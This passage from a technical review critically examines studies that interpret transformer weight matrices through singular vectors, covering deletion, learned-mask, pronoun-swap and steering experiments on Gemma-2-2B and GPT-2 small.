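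These averages make the singular vectors look less useful than they are. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions captures about 0.04% of the output, so even 1.2 points is about 30 times the random share. Singular vectors are also orthogonal, so their shares add up. By default, the method uses two vectors from each of 18 slices of W_out and compares these 36 vectors with the same number of singular vectors. If Manvi and Tajreen used those settings here, the top 36 singular vectors together captured about 45–60% of the output, although they span less than 2% of the dimensions. The shares of the 36 slice vectors would add up to several hundred percent in every listed layer but the last, which is possible only if many of them point in similar directions.

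So the model may make good use of the top singular vectors as a group, even if each one captures little. The average doesn't show whether that use is spread evenly or concentrated in two or three vectors. Squared length also includes any part of the output that is the same for every token, which can be large without giving later layers any information about the text.

### Removing one singular vector

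To find out whether a direction affects predictions, one can delete its piece from the matrix and run the model again:

W′ = W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The other pieces are unchanged. For an attention head, this is the same as removing the component along vᵢ from each row of W_O, so the head can no longer write in that direction. Millidge and Black point out that the edit needs no optimisation, unlike ROME, an earlier method for changing the facts a language model has learned.

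Deleting the piece removes its direct contribution to each logit, which is proportional to x·uᵢ. When x·uᵢ is zero, deleting the piece has no effect, so a vector that seems unimportant on one prompt may matter on another.

Millidge and Black deleted the fire vector in head 3 of block 22 and ran the model on a prompt that strongly suggested "fire" as the next word. This lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other vectors did. Deleting the third singular vector, which they call the ice vector, raised it.

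The second result needs explaining because they had described fire and ice as opposite ends of one vector. Deleting a piece removes both ends, so deleting one piece can't make the same word both more and less likely on the same prompt. At least two vectors must therefore involve fire or ice. On this prompt, the head was probably writing along the ice vector in the direction that makes "fire" less likely, and the deletion removed that effect.

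The test supports the token list for the fire vector, but it is an easy case because only one block comes after block 22, so most of the effect is the direct one that the token list describes. Millidge and Black called the effect robust in the comments, but the post shows only one prompt. A general claim about singular vectors would need tests on many vectors and prompts.

They also found that deleting one vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, even when it clearly changed the targeted logit. They attribute this to similar processing in many layers. If ten heads each add 0.5 to the logit of "fire", deleting one of them removes only 10% of the total increase. So when deleting a direction has little effect, the model can manage without it but may still use it.

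To deal with this redundancy, one commenter suggested finding every write direction in the model that corresponds to fire, removing its direct contribution to the output, and checking whether the model still predicts "fire" where it should. Another asked what would happen if you deleted every unreadable vector, or every readable one. Millidge and Black hadn't tried this and suspected it would do too much damage to be informative. This experiment would still be the most direct comparison of readability with importance, if the two groups wrote a similar amount on real text.

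Deletion can also exaggerate a vector's importance. If a piece writes roughly the same vector in every context, later layers will have adapted to it, and deleting it disrupts them even though it carries no information about the text. Replacing x·uᵢ with a typical value instead of zero avoids this problem.

### Learned masks in GPT-2 small

*Beyond Components*, by Areeb Ahmad, Abhinav Joshi and Ashutosh Modi, uses a replacement of this kind to test all the directions of GPT-2 small at once. They decomposed the query-key and OV matrices of every head and both matrices of every MLP, with the bias terms included. Each singular direction k then got an adjustable number mₖ between 0 and 1, called a mask. For OV and MLP matrices, the output becomes

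Σₖ σₖ ((mₖx + (1 − mₖ)x′)·uₖ) vₖᵀ

where x′ is the input that the matrix receives when the model reads a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer. With a mask of 1, the direction responds to the real prompt. With a mask of 0, it behaves as if the model had read the altered one.

They left the model's weights alone and trained only the masks, to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ Σₖ mₖ

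The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the full model's. The second penalises every direction that stays on. They trained separate masks for three tasks:

- **Names:** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Years:** complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that give a later year.
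- **Pronouns:** complete "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| | Names | Years | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions dropped | 91.3% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| KL divergence | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Exact match | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, masked model | 0.70 | not given | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, full model | 0.79 | not given | 0.77 |

If the KL divergence of 0.21 is in nats, the masked model typically gives about 19% less probability to a token drawn from the full model's predictions. Exact match seems to be how often the two models rank the same token first. It is low when the models predict years, probably because many answers are valid. For a treaty that began in 1314, any ending from 15 to 99 works, so a small change in the probabilities can make a different year the most likely. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the masked model still predicts years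 later than the starting year.

The masks kept a small percentage of GPT-2 small's roughly 37,000 directions, but that is still a large number: about 3,200 for names, 1,800 for years and 1,200 for pronouns, even though the pronoun task is only a choice between "he" and "she".

The study also doesn't show that the model could do these tasks with only 3–9% of its directions. A mask of zero deletes a direction only in the query-key matrices. A dropped OV or MLP direction still writes to the residual stream, using the altered prompt as its input, so the model still has access to everything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a pronoun should come next. The masks therefore identify the directions that carry the difference between the two prompts.

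#### Are the largest singular values the ones that matter?

Ahmad and colleagues report that their masks gave a much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection. This fits the distinction between amplification and use. They refer readers to the appendix for the figures, but the appendix has no such comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Some advantage is unsurprising, because they trained the masks on the task and chose the other sets without using it.

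Masks on any complete set of perpendicular directions can switch parts of a matrix on and off, so a more demanding comparison would be to train the same masks on rotated directions, as in the rotation test for token lists. If it took many more active masks to reach the same KL divergence with rotated directions, that would be good evidence that singular vectors are natural units of the computation. The study doesn't report this comparison.

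Earlier research provides better support for the masks. Many of the heads that other researchers had already found to matter on the names task have high masks.

A direction can still contribute to the task when its mask is near zero. In head 1 of layer 9, several query-key directions direct attention to the last two digits of the starting year, which the model needs for the years task. Direction 26 gives those digits its highest score in 90.9% of prompts but has a mask close to zero, while direction 59 does so in 81.8% and has a mask of 1. Because training penalizes active masks, it tends to drop directions that others can replace. The directions that remain are therefore one set that is enough for the task, not a complete list of those that contribute.

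#### Three directions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 6 of layer 9, a "name mover" that attends to names and copies them. They describe three of its query-key directions:

| Singular index | Proposed role | Evidence | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | detects the start of the text | scores the first token 20–25 times higher than later ones | 0.53 |
| 7 | separates people from actions | averages +3.5 for names and −4.4 for verbs such as "went" | 0.64 |
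| 28 | picks out names, especially at first mention | 5.2 for the first "Kevin", 2.1 for the second | 0.97 |

The direction with the highest mask is the 28th, so reading only the top ten vectors would miss it. These roles are based on the scores that tokens receive in real prompts, not on token lists, and they describe what the head attends to rather than what it outputs. They are further evidence that query-key directions can have recognisable functions, even though Millidge and Black could hardly interpret their token lists.

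The labels are approximate, though. Direction 28 gives "and" a score of 2.9 to 3.9, higher than the second "Kevin". That makes sense if the direction helps to find a pair of names joined by "and", but then "names" isn't quite the right label. In another head, direction 20 of the query-key matrix supposedly favours the correct name, but it does so in only 54–59% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance when there are two names to choose from.

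### Readable pronoun vectors, used and unused

The pronoun task offers the clearest comparison between the readability of OV vectors and their use, because Ahmad and colleagues give token lists, singular values, masks and average inputs for the same directions. Multiplying the singular value by the average input gives the amount that each piece writes along vᵢ:

| Vector | Top tokens | Singular value | Mask | Written in "he" prompts | Written in "she" prompts |
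|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7, 1st | herself, her, She | 22.07 | almost 0 | +16.7 | +17.1 |
| Layer 10, head 9, 1st | her, she, herself | 9.15 | 1.00 | −2.5 | +6.0 |
| Layer 9, head 7, 2nd | His, he, himself | 8.87 | 1.00 | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| Layer 9, head 7, 1st | their, they | 9.23 | 1.00 | −3.1 | −1.6 |

The vector in layer 11 has a clear feminine theme and the largest singular value in the table. It writes far more than the others, but almost the same amount whether the prompt is about David or Mary, so it can't help the model choose between them. Ahmad and colleagues present it as a direction that the task doesn't use.

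That is right for the choice of pronoun, but the vector is still active. Its mask can be zero because the altered prompt supplies nearly the same input. Deleting the piece with the formula above would remove a strong push towards feminine words in every prompt, and might well change the answers.

A vector's effect also depends on the sign of its input. The masculine vector in layer 9 has most of its effect in "she" prompts, where it lowers the logits of masculine words. The vector for "their" has a negative input on average in both kinds of prompt, so here it makes "their" and "they" less likely. Someone who saw only its token list would probably conclude that the head promotes those words.

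#### Swapping the inputs

To test whether these directions affect the answer, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the input to each gender-related direction with its average from prompts of the other gender. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream, sometimes after multiplying it by a constant. The table shows the average gap between the logits of the correct and the opposite pronoun, and how many of the model's originally correct choices switched:

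| Multiplier | Gap, "he" prompts | Switched to "she" | Gap, "she" prompts | Switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | +2.53 | | +2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

The study's main claim is that these interventions flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy, which they do only when amplified. Results at large multipliers aren't very informative, because adding enough of any vector that favours "she" over "he" just before the unembedding will produce "she". Only the row for a multiplier of 1 uses inputs of the size the model itself produces.

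The large difference between the genders in that row may be an artefact. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 moves the gap by 2.72 in "he" prompts and 2.74 in "she" prompts, and each further step has a similar effect. Extrapolating back to a multiplier of zero gives +1.62 and +3.75, not the reported +2.53 and +2.84. Both extrapolated values are off by 0.91 in favour of "she". The offset is almost the same when the study swaps only the masculine or only the feminine directions. A bias term included in one calculation but not the other would explain the discrepancy, though the study doesn't discuss it.

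Without the offset, the swap at normal strength moves the gap by about 2.7 logits for both genders. The average "he" and "she" prompts are about 5.4 logits apart (2.53 + 2.84), so these directions account for roughly half the difference. This is less striking than a perfect reversal, but it is better evidence that the model uses these directions.

Ahmad and colleagues measured only the direct effect of these directions. They added the change after the last block, so it could not affect the computation in later layers. They also did not compare these directions with others of the same size. They say that the causal role of each direction in the whole model remains unclear, and that they tested only GPT-2 small on standard tasks.

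### Units in the MLP

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Xue and Andrzejak, makes a similar case for the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 family. They call each singular piece a detector-effector unit. The detector is the read direction, which responds to a pattern in the input, and the effector is the write direction. Subspace Contribution Analysis then measures how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They report that this identifies the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods such as sparse autoencoders, while staying faithful to the weights.

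The formula for a piece's direct contribution to a logit is the same for W_out as for an attention head, with the row of neuron activations m in place of x. Since m·uᵢ is measured by running the model on real text, a score based on this contribution reflects how strongly the text activates the piece as well as how much the piece amplifies its input. But the detector uᵢ is a pattern over neurons, so finding what text activates it requires tracing back through the nonlinearity.

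The speed is a real advantage, because an SVD needs no training. Faithfulness to the weights is a weaker argument for singular vectors in particular. The singular pieces do add up exactly to the original matrix, but so do the pieces from any rotation. For any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors qᵢ,

W = Σᵢ (Wqᵢ)qᵢᵀ

A case for singular vectors therefore has to rest on their contributions being more concentrated, or easier to understand, than those of other directions.

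### Does adding a direction promote its tokens?

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, but not whether its token list is accurate. Manvi and Tajreen tested the token lists by steering, adding the direction to the residual stream at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They ranked all the tokens by the average change in their logits over up to eight short texts, and measured the correlation between this ranking and the one from token projection. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

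| Layers | Directions from W_out | Directions from the attention output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The 0.91 correlation is close to what the architecture guarantees, because only the final normalisation comes between the last MLP and the unembedding. The attention output in the same layer also passes through that MLP, which probably explains its lower correlation.

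In layers 0 to 5, the token list of a direction from W_out is almost useless for predicting which tokens the direction makes more likely. This fits the explanation that the unembedding is the wrong way to translate early-layer directions into tokens. Even in layers 13 to 17, past the middle of the network, the correlation is at most 0.35. The correlation covers the whole vocabulary, so the top few tokens could be right even when the overall order is wrong. Still, a clear list from a middle layer may not describe what the direction does.

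Manvi and Tajreen steered with slice vectors, not with the singular vectors of whole matrices. The general trend with depth should carry over, because later layers process a direction regardless of how researchers found it, but the exact correlations may not.

Aquin Labs also reports that all 182 combinations of layer and matrix passed its tests, but this means little because the thresholds are very lenient. To pass the steering test, a set of directions needed a correlation of only 0.05, or an average overlap equivalent to about two shared tokens between two lists of 20. Layers 0 to 5 didn't have to pass it. The software also tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best one that passed. Aquin Labs designed both the method and the tests, and used a single model, so the layer-by-layer measurements are more useful than the pass rate.
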